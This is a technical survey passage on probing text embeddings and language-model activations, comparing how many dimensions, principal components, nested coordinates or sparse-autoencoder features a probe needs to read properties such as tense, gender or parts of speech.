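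*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* uses a setup closer to mean pooling without fine-tuning. For some properties, its probes use one layer at a time, with each feed-forward unit's activation averaged over a whole passage. Single units were enough to identify French text, Go code, and US patent documents.

Averaging token vectors suits properties like language and genre. Nearly every word in a French passage is evidence that the text is French, so averaging over a longer passage gives a clearer signal, but it also dilutes the effect of a single *not*. A mean-pooled encoder may therefore look focal for language or genre and dispersed for negation, even if its token vectors encode all three equally sharply.

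### Architecture and language

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues found that fastText concentrates information in fewer dimensions than BERT. Their comparison covered 36 languages but used single words and only BERT's final layer. With the best two dimensions they found, fastText averaged 0.306 normalized mutual information, about twice BERT's score. The gap narrowed to 0.053 at 50 dimensions, where the search stopped. So BERT's vectors hold almost as much readable information, but a probe needs more dimensions to extract it.

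Their counts of 10 dimensions for fastText and 35 for BERT are roughly where the average curves flatten, and were not set by a fixed threshold. The two are much closer as shares of the full vector, at 3.3 percent of fastText's 300 dimensions and 4.6 percent of BERT's 768.

One plausible reason for the difference is that fastText builds a word's vector from the letter sequences in it, so an ending such as *-ed* contributes the same numbers to every word that has it. BERT's vector also reflects the rest of the sentence, most of which is noise to a probe for tense.

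The pattern has exceptions. BERT was more focal than fastText in the Indic languages, where it was already ahead at two dimensions. With 50 dimensions, BERT carried more information than fastText about animacy, gender and number, but less about most other attributes. Neighbouring words often help identify gender and number, because articles and adjectives agree with the noun.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dropped any attribute value that occurred with fewer than 100 different words, which removed definiteness in Portuguese because only articles mark it. Their averages therefore leave out the closed-class properties that other studies found most focal, which limits how far the numbers generalize. Their curves also can't fall, so overfitting by the Gaussian probe would appear as flattening and may explain part of it, although accuracy with 50 dimensions was about as high as with the full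 vector.

The number of dimensions needed for a whole task can hide differences between architectures. BERT and XLNet both needed 400 for parts of speech, but Durrani and colleagues found that XLNet's were more specialized. XLNet used fewer dimensions for each label, and its labels shared fewer dimensions than BERT's, where one dimension often served several labels. A probe for nouns alone might therefore reveal a difference that doesn't appear in the curve for all parts of speech.

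Stańczak and colleagues compared languages within one model, multilingual BERT, using single words and one 768-dimensional layer. Their curves for grammatical gender rose more slowly in Russian and Polish than in Arabic and Portuguese, especially over the first few dimensions. They concluded that gender is more dispersed in Russian and Polish, but noted that these languages have three genders, while Arabic and Portuguese have two.

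The number of genders alone could produce the difference. Suppose a dimension takes one value for one gender and another value for the rest, with no noise. With two equally common genders, it removes all the uncertainty about gender, so normalized mutual information is 1. With three equally common genders, it removes only 0.918 of the 1.585 bits of uncertainty, which gives 0.58. The probe then needs a second dimension even though the first has no noise. A fairer comparison would restrict all four languages to masculine and feminine words.

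Different languages often share their most informative dimensions. Stańczak and colleagues compared the top 30 dimensions for grammatical number in several languages and found significant overlap among Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic. Two random lists of 30 would have about one dimension in common. Russian and Polish, which are closely related, also overlapped on case and especially on gender. These overlaps are unlikely to be an accident of one treebank, which suggests that a ranking can reflect something stable about the encoder.

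### Model size

A larger model has more room, so it might give more properties a dimension of their own. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* tested this on its seven Pythia models. Each probe used between one and 256 units from a single feed-forward layer, and the paper reports the score from the best layer.

On average, larger models needed fewer units, but the trend varied by property. It was clearest for programming languages and facts about people, such as their occupation. The number of units needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with model size. For some of the simplest features of the text, the smallest models seemed to need the fewest units.

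The paper offers two explanations, which predict opposite effects of model size on the number of units a probe needs. Larger models learn rarer things, so a fact may get its own unit only in a large enough model, whereas even a small model learns parts of speech. But a larger model may also split a broad category into narrower ones. It might have separate units for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting in online posts, rather than a single unit for words in capitals. A probe for capitals would then need more units in the larger model.

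The comparison also favours large models simply because they have more units to choose from. The smallest model has six layers of 2,048 units, or about 12,000 in total, and the largest has 32 layers of 16,384, or about half a million. The best unit in the largest model will tend to beat the best in the smallest even if neither model is better organized. This effect is probably modest, since it should have raised the scores for parts of speech too.

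In models of every size, a few units were not enough for a probe to recognize particular prefixes and suffixes or to tell false statements from true ones, so these properties never became focal. For false statements, accuracy kept rising until the probe had about 1,024 units, where it reached 90 percent in the best layer. The paper's interpretation is that the probe was detecting signs of an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself. If so, the slowly rising curve describes how well the probe detects unexpected words, although the statements were labeled true or false.

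*Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) also found that probes needed more neurons for tasks that test factual knowledge. On most language tasks, 256 neurons or fewer were enough for their best accuracy, but factual tasks took more than that. Durrani and colleagues saw no relation between a model's size and its dimension counts, but they could hardly have detected one with only four models of different designs.

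### Why the counts have no common scale

All six studies found that, for at least some properties, a probe can drop most of the dimensions and lose little. They also found large differences between properties within the same model. The numbers are much harder to compare across studies.

| Study | What the vector represents | Dimensions to choose from | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2018 | Word | About 2,000, both layers | Top 10, 15 or 20 percent |
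| Durrani and colleagues | Word | 3,072 to 9,984, all layers | Within 0.5 points of baseline |
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2020 | Word, or sentence after fine-tuning | 9,984, all layers | 97 percent of baseline |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Word | 300 or 768, one layer | Where the curve flattens, up to 50 |
| Stańczak and colleagues | Word | 768, one layer | None |
| *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* | Token, or average over a passage | 2,048 to 16,384, one layer | Fixed sizes from 1 to 256 |

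Converting the budgets to percentages doesn't make them comparable. Durrani and colleagues' 400 dimensions for parts of speech are 4 percent of BERT's 9,984, and Torroba Hennigen and colleagues' 35 for grammatical attributes are 4.6 percent of the 768 in a single layer. The percentages are similar, but 400 dimensions is more than ten times 35 and would fill about half a layer. Part of the gap comes from the tasks, since parts of speech have about 45 labels and most grammatical attributes have only a few.

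The 9,984 dimensions are also highly repetitive. Dalvi and colleagues (2020) grouped dimensions whose values rise and fall together and kept one at random from each group, without using labels. They could discard 85 percent of BERT's dimensions this way with no loss in average accuracy. When they grouped only the most similar dimensions, about 95 percent of the groups lay within one layer or adjacent ones. Joining all the layers therefore inflates the total, so any budget looks small as a share of it.

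Counts differ even for the same task in the same model. For parts of speech in BERT, Durrani and colleagues needed 250 dimensions to come within 2 points of the baseline. Dalvi and colleagues needed 290 under the 97 percent rule, which should require fewer because it allows a loss of almost 3 points. The two groups share most of their members and use the same ranking method, but they chose the penalties on the probe's weights differently and may have trained on different amounts of text. Choices like these can evidently change the count by 40 dimensions.

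Step size adds more imprecision. Durrani and colleagues' one-percent steps are about 100 dimensions in BERT and 31 in ELMo. A reported count of 400 dimensions in BERT therefore means between 301 and 400, and the true counts for BERT and XLNet, which are reported as identical, may differ by up to 99. Comparing properties within one study is safer than comparing the same property across studies.

### Newer models

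Apart from Pythia, the models in the six studies date from 2019 or earlier, and few people would choose any of them as a sentence encoder today. The nearest recent counterpart is *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, which probes six language models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. It uses one vector per sentence, which joins the last token's representations from all layers.

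The researchers built the training data from 50,000 sentences from news text and books. They paired each sentence with an ungrammatical version, made by inserting random words, deleting words, or shuffling five neighbouring words. One result is "She bursts into tears fringe and walks away." They then tested the probe on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs with much subtler errors, such as a verb that doesn't agree with its subject.

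Probes restricted to 0.01 percent of the dimensions, or about ten, still worked well on BLiMP. This required no fine-tuning, so a sentence-level property can have a small budget without it. The errors in the test sentences differ from those in the training sentences, so the probe can't have relied only on traces of random insertion and shuffling. But the lasso selected those ten or so dimensions from a pool of roughly 100,000.

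Blicharz and Grunwald's 2026 study of machine-written text also draws on all layers, but its encoder is still BERT.

Other recent work has moved from reading properties to testing model behaviour. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that support a common computation, without naming the computation in advance. On 10.3 percent of held-out prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons within one layer passed tests for both necessity and sufficiency. Some of the groups handle grammatical agreement, which fits the idea that certain grammatical properties are focal, but the tests produce no accuracy curve.

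Nobody seems to have drawn these curves from annotated text for a sentence encoder from 2025 or 2026. The older counts may not apply to newer encoders, because an encoder such as EmbeddingGemma mixes its coordinates after pooling and its training rewards similarity between whole texts. Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks would be a good place to start.

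## Comparisons with random and low-ranked dimensions

A small k95 shows that a few dimensions are enough for a probe, but other dimensions might have worked just as well. If any eight dimensions of an embedding give about the same accuracy as the top eight, the property is spread across the vector, and a k95 of 8 is not evidence that it is concentrated in a few dimensions. A second curve, computed from randomly chosen dimensions, can distinguish the two cases.

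### The gap between the two curves

Let A_top(k) be the accuracy with the top k dimensions. Let A_random(k) be the average accuracy over many random sets of k dimensions, with a new probe for each set. The gap is

gap(k) = A_top(k) − A_random(k).

A small k95 is evidence of concentration only if the gap is large at that k. The gap always shrinks to zero at the full vector, because every ranking then includes the same dimensions. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) plots a similar comparison for three embedding models whose training favours the first dimensions. In these models, the advantage of the first k dimensions over a shuffled order peaks early and then disappears.

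The table gives the gap for four properties in the Gaussian model. The first three are the focal, decaying and even properties from earlier, which have independent dimensions and a baseline of 96.0 percent. The fourth, a redundant property, has d = 2 in all 768 dimensions and a noise correlation of 0.9 between every pair.

| Property | k95 | Top ten (%) | Random ten (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
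| Focal | 2 | 96.0 | at most 57.9 | at least 38 |
| Decaying | 42 | 86.7 | at most 57.9 | at least 29 |
| Even | 459 | 57.9 | 57.9 | 0 |
| Redundant | 1 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 0 |

Ten random dimensions hold the same average share of D² in each of the first three properties. For the focal and decaying properties, a few sets of ten hold a large share and many hold a small one. Accuracy rises more and more slowly with D², so the large-share sets can't make up for the small-share ones, and average accuracy can't exceed the even property's 57.9 percent.

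The redundant property has the smallest k95 of the four and no gap. The even property also has no gap, but its random curve starts near chance, while the redundant property's random curve is close to its baseline from the start.

A missing gap between the ranked and random curves can also mean that the ranking failed. The random curve doesn't depend on the ranking, so if ten random dimensions come close to the baseline, the information is redundant. If both curves stay low, the property may be dispersed or the ranking may be poor.

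The spread in accuracy among random sets also helps distinguish the focal property from the redundant one. A random set of 100 dimensions has a 13 percent chance of including the focal property's best dimension, which gives 89 percent accuracy by itself. Most sets will miss that dimension and do much worse, whereas all sets do equally well on the redundant property.

Some studies, such as Karwa and Singh's, compare the top dimensions only with the lowest-ranked ones. This test is easier to pass than a comparison with random dimensions, because the lowest-ranked dimensions were placed last for being weak.

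When dimensions come from several layers, the random sets should match the selected set layer by layer. Otherwise a ranking that only finds the right layer will beat them. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) does this for neurons that help detect false answers from language models, using 250 random sets at each size from 4 to 256. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size in all three models. On other data, the selected neurons in the Qwen model never beat the random average, and without the random sets this result might have been mistaken for a successful search.

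### Zeroing four fifths of the dimensions

Durrani and colleagues ranked the dimensions from all layers and compared the top fifth with a random fifth and the bottom fifth. For BERT, each fifth contained about 2,000 of the 9,984 dimensions. They tested each one with the probe they had trained on the full vector, setting all other dimensions to zero.

| Task | All (%) | Top fifth (%) | Random fifth (%) | Bottom fifth (%) | Top minus random |
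|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.0 | 90.2 | 28.5 | 16.9 | 61.7 |
| Semantic tags | 92.1 | 84.3 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| Chunking | 95.0 | 89.0 | 75.8 | 66.8 | 13.2 |
| Supertagging | 92.2 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 59.1 | 4.0 |

For supertagging, the random fifth did almost as well as the top fifth. Durrani and colleagues suggest that information about a complex task is more distributed across the network, which makes it redundant. Results from the other models only partly support this. Part-of-speech tagging had the largest gap between the two fifths in all four models, but in ELMo, supertagging had the second-largest gap, at 27 points, and semantic tagging had the smallest, at 5.

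The penalties on the probe's weights may explain some of the differences between tasks. The L1 penalty for parts of speech in BERT was 100 times as strong as for supertagging, and a strong L1 penalty tends to concentrate the weight on fewer dimensions. A random fifth of the dimensions then misses most of those the probe relies on. The penalties can't be the whole explanation, because the semantic tagging probe had the same penalties as the part-of-speech probe but a gap only a third as large.

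The difference between top- and bottom-ranked dimensions is also partly a result of how Durrani and colleagues chose the penalties. They used a score that increased with this difference and decreased with the accuracy lost to the penalties.

Zeroing also makes the remaining dimensions seem less informative than they are. With only the top fifth of dimensions kept, the supertagging probe scored 17 points below its baseline, but a probe retrained on only the top 1,500 dimensions matched the baseline.

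### Retraining on random dimensions

Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, trained a new probe for each set of dimensions. They used vectors from all layers of RoBERTa and ranked the dimensions by elastic-net weights, as Durrani and colleagues had done. In their version of chunking, the probe labels each word as the beginning, inside or end of a phrase, or as a phrase by itself. In a harder version, it also labels the type of phrase. With all dimensions, the probe was 95.9 percent accurate on the simpler version and 90.7 percent on the harder one.

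Probes using the top-ranked, random and bottom-ranked dimensions had almost the same accuracy on both versions, and 20 to 30 percent of the dimensions were enough to match the full probe. Arps and colleagues conclude that a probe can extract syntactic information from any relatively small subset of the dimensions.

In another task, the probe took the concatenated vectors of two words and predicted the type of the smallest phrase containing both. Random dimensions sometimes beat the top-ranked ones. Arps and colleagues attribute this to the ranking, which they found doesn't work well on concatenated vectors.

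Zeroing and retraining lead to opposite conclusions about chunking. With zeroing, Durrani and colleagues' random fifth of the dimensions did 13 points worse than the top fifth, which suggests that some dimensions matter much more than others, but the choice of dimensions hardly mattered after retraining. The two studies used different models and labels, but Dalvi and colleagues' 2018 study found a similar contrast between zeroing and retraining on the same data.

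In the Gaussian model, if the dimensions are independent and each is centred on zero, the best weight for a dimension doesn't depend on which others are present, so zeroing the dropped dimensions gives the same accuracy as retraining the probe without them. A large difference between the two accuracies suggests that the dimensions are correlated or uncentred.

Retraining doesn't always remove the gap. Antverg and Belinkov also retrained their probes, but on at most 150 of the 768 dimensions in one layer. Across their 156 configurations combined, both probes were significantly more accurate with each ranking than with a random order, and significantly more accurate with a random order than with the reversed ranking. The number of dimensions probably explains much of the disagreement with Arps and colleagues, since 20 percent of the dimensions in all RoBERTa's layers is about 2,000, more than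 two whole layers.

Stańczak and colleagues' retrained probes needed more than 250 random dimensions from a single layer to reach 95 percent of their baseline, so a few arbitrary dimensions are far from enough. If ten top-ranked dimensions reached that level for one of the same properties, it would be good evidence that information about the property is concentrated in those dimensions.

Redundancy also makes the rankings harder to interpret. Arps and colleagues made nonsensical sentences by replacing words with others that occur in the same grammatical context, then ranked the dimensions again. After they replaced two thirds of the words, the top tenth of the new ranking shared 21 percent of its dimensions with the top tenth of the original, compared with 10 percent for two random lists. They take this small overlap as evidence that different dimensions capture syntax and meaning. But if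 many sets of dimensions work equally well, a ranking can also change a good deal from one training sample to the next. Comparing two rankings made from separate samples of ordinary sentences would show how much of the difference is due to meaning.

### Removing half of a sentence embedding

*Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) tested whole-text embeddings from six encoders on 26 tasks. In the 14 retrieval tasks, a system ranks documents by how similar their embeddings are to a query's embedding, and it scores higher when the relevant ones are near the top. The other 12 are classification tasks, such as recognizing what a user wants or whether a review is positive.

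The table gives the share of the full score that each encoder kept after losing a random half of its dimensions, averaged over ten random draws. The last two columns give the number of dimensions that raised the average score when removed individually.

| Encoder | Dimensions | Retrieval score kept (%) | Classification score kept (%) | Harmful dimensions, retrieval | Harmful dimensions, classification |
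|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 768 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 595 | 246 |
| Contriever | 768 | 87.3 | 95.4 | 498 | 398 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 95.9 | 97.7 | 308 | 430 |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 99.6 | 98.2 | 2,652 | 1,932 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 384 | 94.6 | 97.4 | 117 | 182 |
| Sentence-T5 | 768 | 95.9 | 97.8 | 204 | 277 |

Takeshita and colleagues summarize the loss as less than 10 percent, which is true of every result except Contriever's on retrieval. The ten draws gave similar results, and removing the last half of the dimensions had much the same effect. E5-Mistral, which is built on a large language model, kept 90 percent of its retrieval score with the first tenth of its dimensions.

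Newer encoders tolerate losing dimensions about as well as older ones. Takeshita et al. (2026), in *To MRL or not to MRL*, cut the last dimensions from eight open encoders, including EmbeddingGemma. Performance generally held up well until they had removed about 80 percent of the dimensions.

Reporting a shortened vector's score as a percentage of the full score can make the vector look better than it is, because the percentage is measured from zero instead of from chance. In the 2025 study, Takeshita and colleagues also halved the final vectors of two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, both models kept more than 96 percent of their score. But every halved version scored exactly 50.07 percent, which is what a model gets by calling every question unanswerable. On school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from about 76 percent to less than 5 percent.

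### Why so little is lost

Takeshita and colleagues tested three explanations from earlier research. The first is anisotropy, where embeddings crowd into a narrow cone and leave much of the space unused. The second is dimensional collapse, where many dimensions are strongly correlated. The third is that a few outlier dimensions with extreme values determine the result.

To test the first two explanations, anisotropy and correlation between dimensions, they trained BERT and T5 as sentence encoders and saved checkpoints during training. Training pulled the embeddings of related sentences together and pushed others apart, which reduces both properties. Later checkpoints were not hurt more by losing half their dimensions, as they should have been if either property explained the robustness. The T5 checkpoints kept about 98 to 102 percent of their retrieval score throughout training, while the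 full score rose.

In T5, the share of the score kept had correlations of 0.36 and −0.47 with two measures of anisotropy, and 0.45 with the average correlation between dimensions. All three signs match the explanations' predictions, but they were reversed in BERT. The test may not have been very sensitive, because the saved copies hardly differed in the amount of collapse. The average correlation between dimensions stayed near 0.09 in T5 and near 0.07 in BERT.

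Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, compared different encoders instead and favoured redundancy. Encoders built on large language models lost almost nothing on classification when their embeddings were cut to about 128 dimensions, less than 4 percent of the original size. E5-large lost about 13 points at the same number of dimensions. These encoders differ in much more than redundancy, so neither study settles the question.

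The evidence against outliers is clearer. Takeshita and colleagues found between one and 32 outlier dimensions per encoder. In five of the six encoders, removing them had the same effect as removing an equal number of other dimensions. In E5-Mistral, removing them gave a slightly higher retrieval score, 0.651 compared with 0.626.

They propose a different explanation, based on the harmful dimensions in the table. If a random half includes both harmful and helpful dimensions, the effects of removing them largely cancel. When they removed only harmful dimensions, Sentence-T5's score rose above the original and Contriever's fell more slowly than usual. When they removed only helpful ones, both models' scores fell quickly.

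This explanation has some weaknesses. Removing any one dimension of E5-large changed the average classification score by less than a thousandth, so chance could determine whether many dimensions appear helpful or harmful. If the same tasks were used to pick the harmful dimensions and measure the improvement, some of that improvement would come from selection alone. Testing one dimension at a time also can't reveal redundancy, because removing one of two identical dimensions changes nothing.

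More than 20 percent of MPNet's dimensions were harmful in five of the 13 retrieval datasets used for this test, which Takeshita and colleagues take as a hint of a systematic pattern. But chance could produce a similar result. If each dimension had an independent 40 percent chance of being harmful in each dataset, about 22 percent would be harmful in exactly five.

The Gaussian model offers a simpler explanation for classification. The even property's dimensions are independent and all helpful, yet removing half of them only lowers accuracy from 96.0 to 89.2 percent. The probe therefore keeps 93 percent of its baseline accuracy without any anisotropy, collapse, outliers or harmful dimensions. Retrieval is similar, because the similarity of two embeddings is a sum over hundreds of dimensions, and a random half of them gives a good estimate of the total.

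None of the 26 tasks is a linguistic probe, so the results don't show that these encoders store tense or negation redundantly. Many words in a review show whether it is positive, and many words in a document show whether it answers a query. But negation may depend on a single word, and an encoder could lose it without doing much worse at retrieval. Still, for some information in these results, any half of the vector works nearly as well as the whole. Good performance with the top-ranked 384 of 768 dimensions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ranking identified the most useful ones.

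### Control tasks and selectivity

Comparisons with random dimensions test the ranking, while control tasks test whether the probe reads the property from the embedding or has memorized its training examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks for word vectors. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

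On ELMo's vectors, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Although the two probes were about equally accurate on parts of speech, the second could have reached its score largely by memorizing words.

Durrani and colleagues measured selectivity before and after reducing BERT's 9,984 dimensions to the selected ones.

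| Task | Selected dimensions | Selectivity, all dimensions | Selectivity, selected dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Chunking | 1,000 | 16.3 | 29.2 |
| Supertagging | 1,500 | 7.3 | 15.1 |

Durrani and colleagues take the rise in selectivity from 14 to 32 points as evidence that the selection works. The rise does show that the smaller probe relies less on memorization, but any probe with fewer inputs has less capacity to memorize. With 44 parts of speech, the full probe has about 439,000 weights and the reduced one has 17,600. Random sets of 400 dimensions might lower the control accuracy just as much. Attributing the rise to the ranking would require the selectivity of random sets of the same size, which they don't report. They do suggest that random dimensions might also perform decently for supertagging, where selectivity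 stayed low.

Selectivity also depends on how hard the control task is. In their two-word task, Arps and colleagues gave each pair of words a random label. There are far more pairs than words, so this control is harder to memorize, and selectivity was 59.9 points, compared with 16.9 for simple chunking. The difference doesn't mean that the two-word probe recovered syntax more faithfully.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that only the probe can supply the answers to a control task. Its probe prompts the language model instead of training a classifier on the vectors. This probe scored 74.5 percent on a control task, although it had appeared in another test to be the probe least able to learn a task by itself. Random labels for words are easier to learn when the vectors clearly identify the words, so low selectivity can reflect the embedding as well as the probe.

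Control tasks need some adjustment for sentence embeddings. Giving each sentence a random label would be useless, because the test sentences are new and no probe could do better than chance. You could instead give each main verb a random label, but in Conneau and colleagues' tense task, no verb form occurs in both the training and test sentences, so memorizing verbs wouldn't help either.

A control's random labels should depend on the shortcut you suspect the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies vectors taken from different positions in a language model's written reasoning. Its probes might succeed by recognizing the position, so one control gives all vectors from the same position the same random label. An equivalent control for Karwa and Singh's sentence pairs would assign one random label to each sentence length.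 If ten top-ranked dimensions predicted those labels as well as they predicted negation, the probe might be measuring length.

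## Curves for principal components, nested embeddings and learned features

Nearly all the curves so far count an encoder's own coordinates. A curve partly reflects that choice, because rotating the space can make a property concentrated in a few coordinates look spread across many, or the reverse. Researchers have also drawn curves for principal components, for nested embeddings whose training fixes the order of the coordinates, and for features that a second network learns from the vectors.

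### Principal components

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction in which they vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. Switching to principal components is a rotation, so it loses no information. It also orders the dimensions by variance without using labels.

Raunak, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space*, tested this ranking on 300-dimensional vectors from fastText and two similar systems, GloVe and word2vec. They represented each sentence by the average of its word vectors and gave the probe the top, middle or bottom 100 components. They used two of Conneau and colleagues' ten tasks, identifying the sentence's top constituents and identifying the depth of its parse tree.

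| Word vectors | Components | Share of variance (%) | Top constituents (%) | Tree depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1–100 | 52.9 | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| GloVe | 101–200 | 37.1 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| GloVe | 201–300 | 10.0 | 27.1 | 26.9 |
| word2vec | 1–100 | 62.8 | 23.9 | 42.5 |
| word2vec | 101–200 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 43.5 |
| word2vec | 201–300 | 15.1 | 23.7 | 44.6 |
| fastText | 1–100 | 74.5 | 31.2 | 50.7 |
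| fastText | 101–200 | 16.2 | 29.3 | 51.0 |
| fastText | 201–300 | 9.3 | 30.6 | 56.8 |

The bottom hundred components beat the middle hundred in five of six comparisons and the top hundred in two. Most of the differences are small, but if accuracy followed variance, the bottom hundred would have lost by wide margins. Raunak and colleagues also probed each GloVe component separately. Accuracy showed no trend with variance, and for each task the best component was in the bottom hundred.

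The labels for top constituents and tree depth may be swapped for word2vec and fastText. Both do much better on tree depth, which is odd because the full GloVe vector scores 68 percent on top constituents and only 37 percent on tree depth. A swap wouldn't change the number of wins.

Variance predicted a component's usefulness better on nine other sentence tasks, such as recognizing sentiment. On these tasks, the hundred components with the highest variance outperformed the hundred with the lowest in 25 of 27 comparisons. When Raunak and colleagues added GloVe components ten at a time in order of variance, accuracy on them levelled off at about 200 components.

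Variance is a poor way to rank components for a linear probe, because the probe can multiply a small input by a large weight. In the earlier suppressor example, ranking by variance puts the sum of the two dimensions first, but the sum alone gives only 69.6 percent accuracy, while their difference, which has low variance, gives 98.7 percent.

A ranking that uses labels works especially well on principal components, because they are uncorrelated over the data that define them. In a linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, R² is simply the sum of each input's squared correlation with the label. In the Gaussian model with two equally common classes, accuracy is

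Φ( √(R² / (1 − R²)) ),

which rises with R² at a rate that never increases. Sorting the components by their correlation with the label therefore gives the best set at every k, and the curve can't jump late. A component that is uncorrelated with the label adds nothing, so there are no suppressors. The resulting curve shows how many uncorrelated directions a probe needs, while a curve ordered by variance shows whether the property lies in the directions where the embeddings vary most.

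In some current language models, the first principal component accounts for nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that its share was 70 to 99.9 percent in the middle layers of ten models. The cause is massive activations, extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions. Leaving out the first token reduced the share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 percent, so a 95 percent variance threshold would keep only one component. These results are for token vectors inside the models, not finished sentence embeddings.

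### Nested embeddings

Matryoshka embeddings, named after Russian nesting dolls, still work when you keep only the first m coordinates. Many encoders learn by contrastive training, which makes the embeddings of related texts more similar than those of unrelated ones. For a text x, its partner x⁺ and the candidate texts x_j in a batch, which include the partner, the loss on the first m coordinates is

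L_m = −log( exp(s_m(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_m(x, x_j)/τ) ),

where s_m is the cosine similarity computed from those coordinates and τ is a constant. Ordinary training uses only the full length. Matryoshka training, as *MIC* (2026) defines it, applies the loss at several lengths at once. *X-Embedding* (2026), a system for searching patents, uses two lengths:

L = λL₆₄ + (1 − λ)L₁₀₂₄, with λ between 0 and 1.

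Cosine similarity doesn't change under rotation, so a loss on the full vector alone is the same for any order of the coordinates. Adding L₆₄ removes part of this freedom, because moving information out of the first 64 coordinates now raises the loss. But you can still rotate those 64 among themselves, or the other 960 among themselves, without changing the loss. The objective determines what information goes in each block, but not the order within a block. If a property's k95 in this encoder were 20, the training objective wouldn't explain why it wasn't 40.

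*Peeling the Matryoshka* compared early coordinates with a shuffled order by measuring how often a concept's ten nearest neighbours share its place in a taxonomy. For Qwen3-Embedding, an encoder with about 0.6 billion parameters, the early coordinates did better in 49 of 55 combinations of length and taxonomic level.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* tests the same encoder on the number of propositions in a sentence. Its probe is a linear regression trained on 5,062 Wikipedia sentences and tested on 539. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and human counts after removing the effect of sentence length. It also shows how often the probe correctly picks which of two equally long sentences has more propositions (chance is 50 percent).

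| Coordinates kept | 0.6B encoder, correlation | 0.6B encoder, pairs (%) | 4B encoder, correlation | 4B encoder, pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.359 | 67.2 | – | – |
| 256 | 0.409 | 68.6 | 0.422 | 68.7 |
| 512 | 0.421 | 69.1 | – | – |
| 1,024 | 0.399 | 66.9 | 0.434 | 69.3 |
| 2,560 | – | – | 0.455 | 71.0 |

The smaller encoder did better with 512 coordinates than with its full 1,024. The full vector includes everything in its first half, so either the probe estimated the extra weights badly or the difference is chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the full vector's correlation runs from 0.317 to 0.472, which includes the 0.421 reached with 512 coordinates. Its interval for pairs runs from 65.1 to 68.8 percent, which just excludes the 69.1 percent reached with 512. But the interval for pairs was calculated as if the 2,341 pairs were independent, and they come from only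 539 sentences, so it is probably too narrow. The larger encoder shows no such drop.

*Peeling the Matryoshka* reports a similar peak at 512 of 768 coordinates for another encoder, Nomic, in reconstructing a taxonomy from embeddings. One score rises to 0.551 at 512 and falls to 0.479 for the full vector, while another is highest for the full vector, at 0.906 compared with 0.885. The study trained a single probe on embeddings cut to random lengths instead of a new probe for each length, so the drop may also come from sharing weights across lengths.

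A curve over the first k coordinates adds them in the same order for every property. If it rises early, the property can be read from the leading coordinates, which training made usable on their own. A late rise could mean that the property is spread across many coordinates or that it depends on a single late one, such as coordinate 900. Distinguishing these cases requires ranking the coordinates separately for that property. The proposition study has no shuffled control, so a random 512 coordinates might have done as well as the first 512.

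### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that rewrites a vector as a longer list of mostly zero features, learns those features without labels. In the basic version, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAEBench*, the features h and the reconstructed vector x̂ are

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E) and x̂ = W_D h + b_D,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes

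‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|h_i|.

The squared error keeps the reconstruction close to the original vector, and the penalty pushes most features to zero. Each feature corresponds to one column of W_D, which is a direction in the original space. For Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 coordinates, Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to about 65,000 features, of which typically between 20 and 200 are active at once. Unlike a rotation, the autoencoder can lose information, because its reconstruction is imperfect.

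Most of the published curves use vectors from inside language models. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead learns 12,288 features from sentence embeddings. Its examples include features for music reviews, storm damage and the punk band the Ramones, which are topics and names, not grammatical properties.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a few autoencoder features are enough for 35 binary classification tasks, such as recognizing a person's profession from a biography or the language of a document. They averaged each feature over the tokens of a text, kept the k features whose means differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression probe on those. For every autoencoder they tested, this probe beat one trained on the same number of original coordinates, which scored 65 percent in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. *Scaling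 and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had found the same advantage for the best single feature on 61 tasks, and *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports it at k = 1, 2 and 5.

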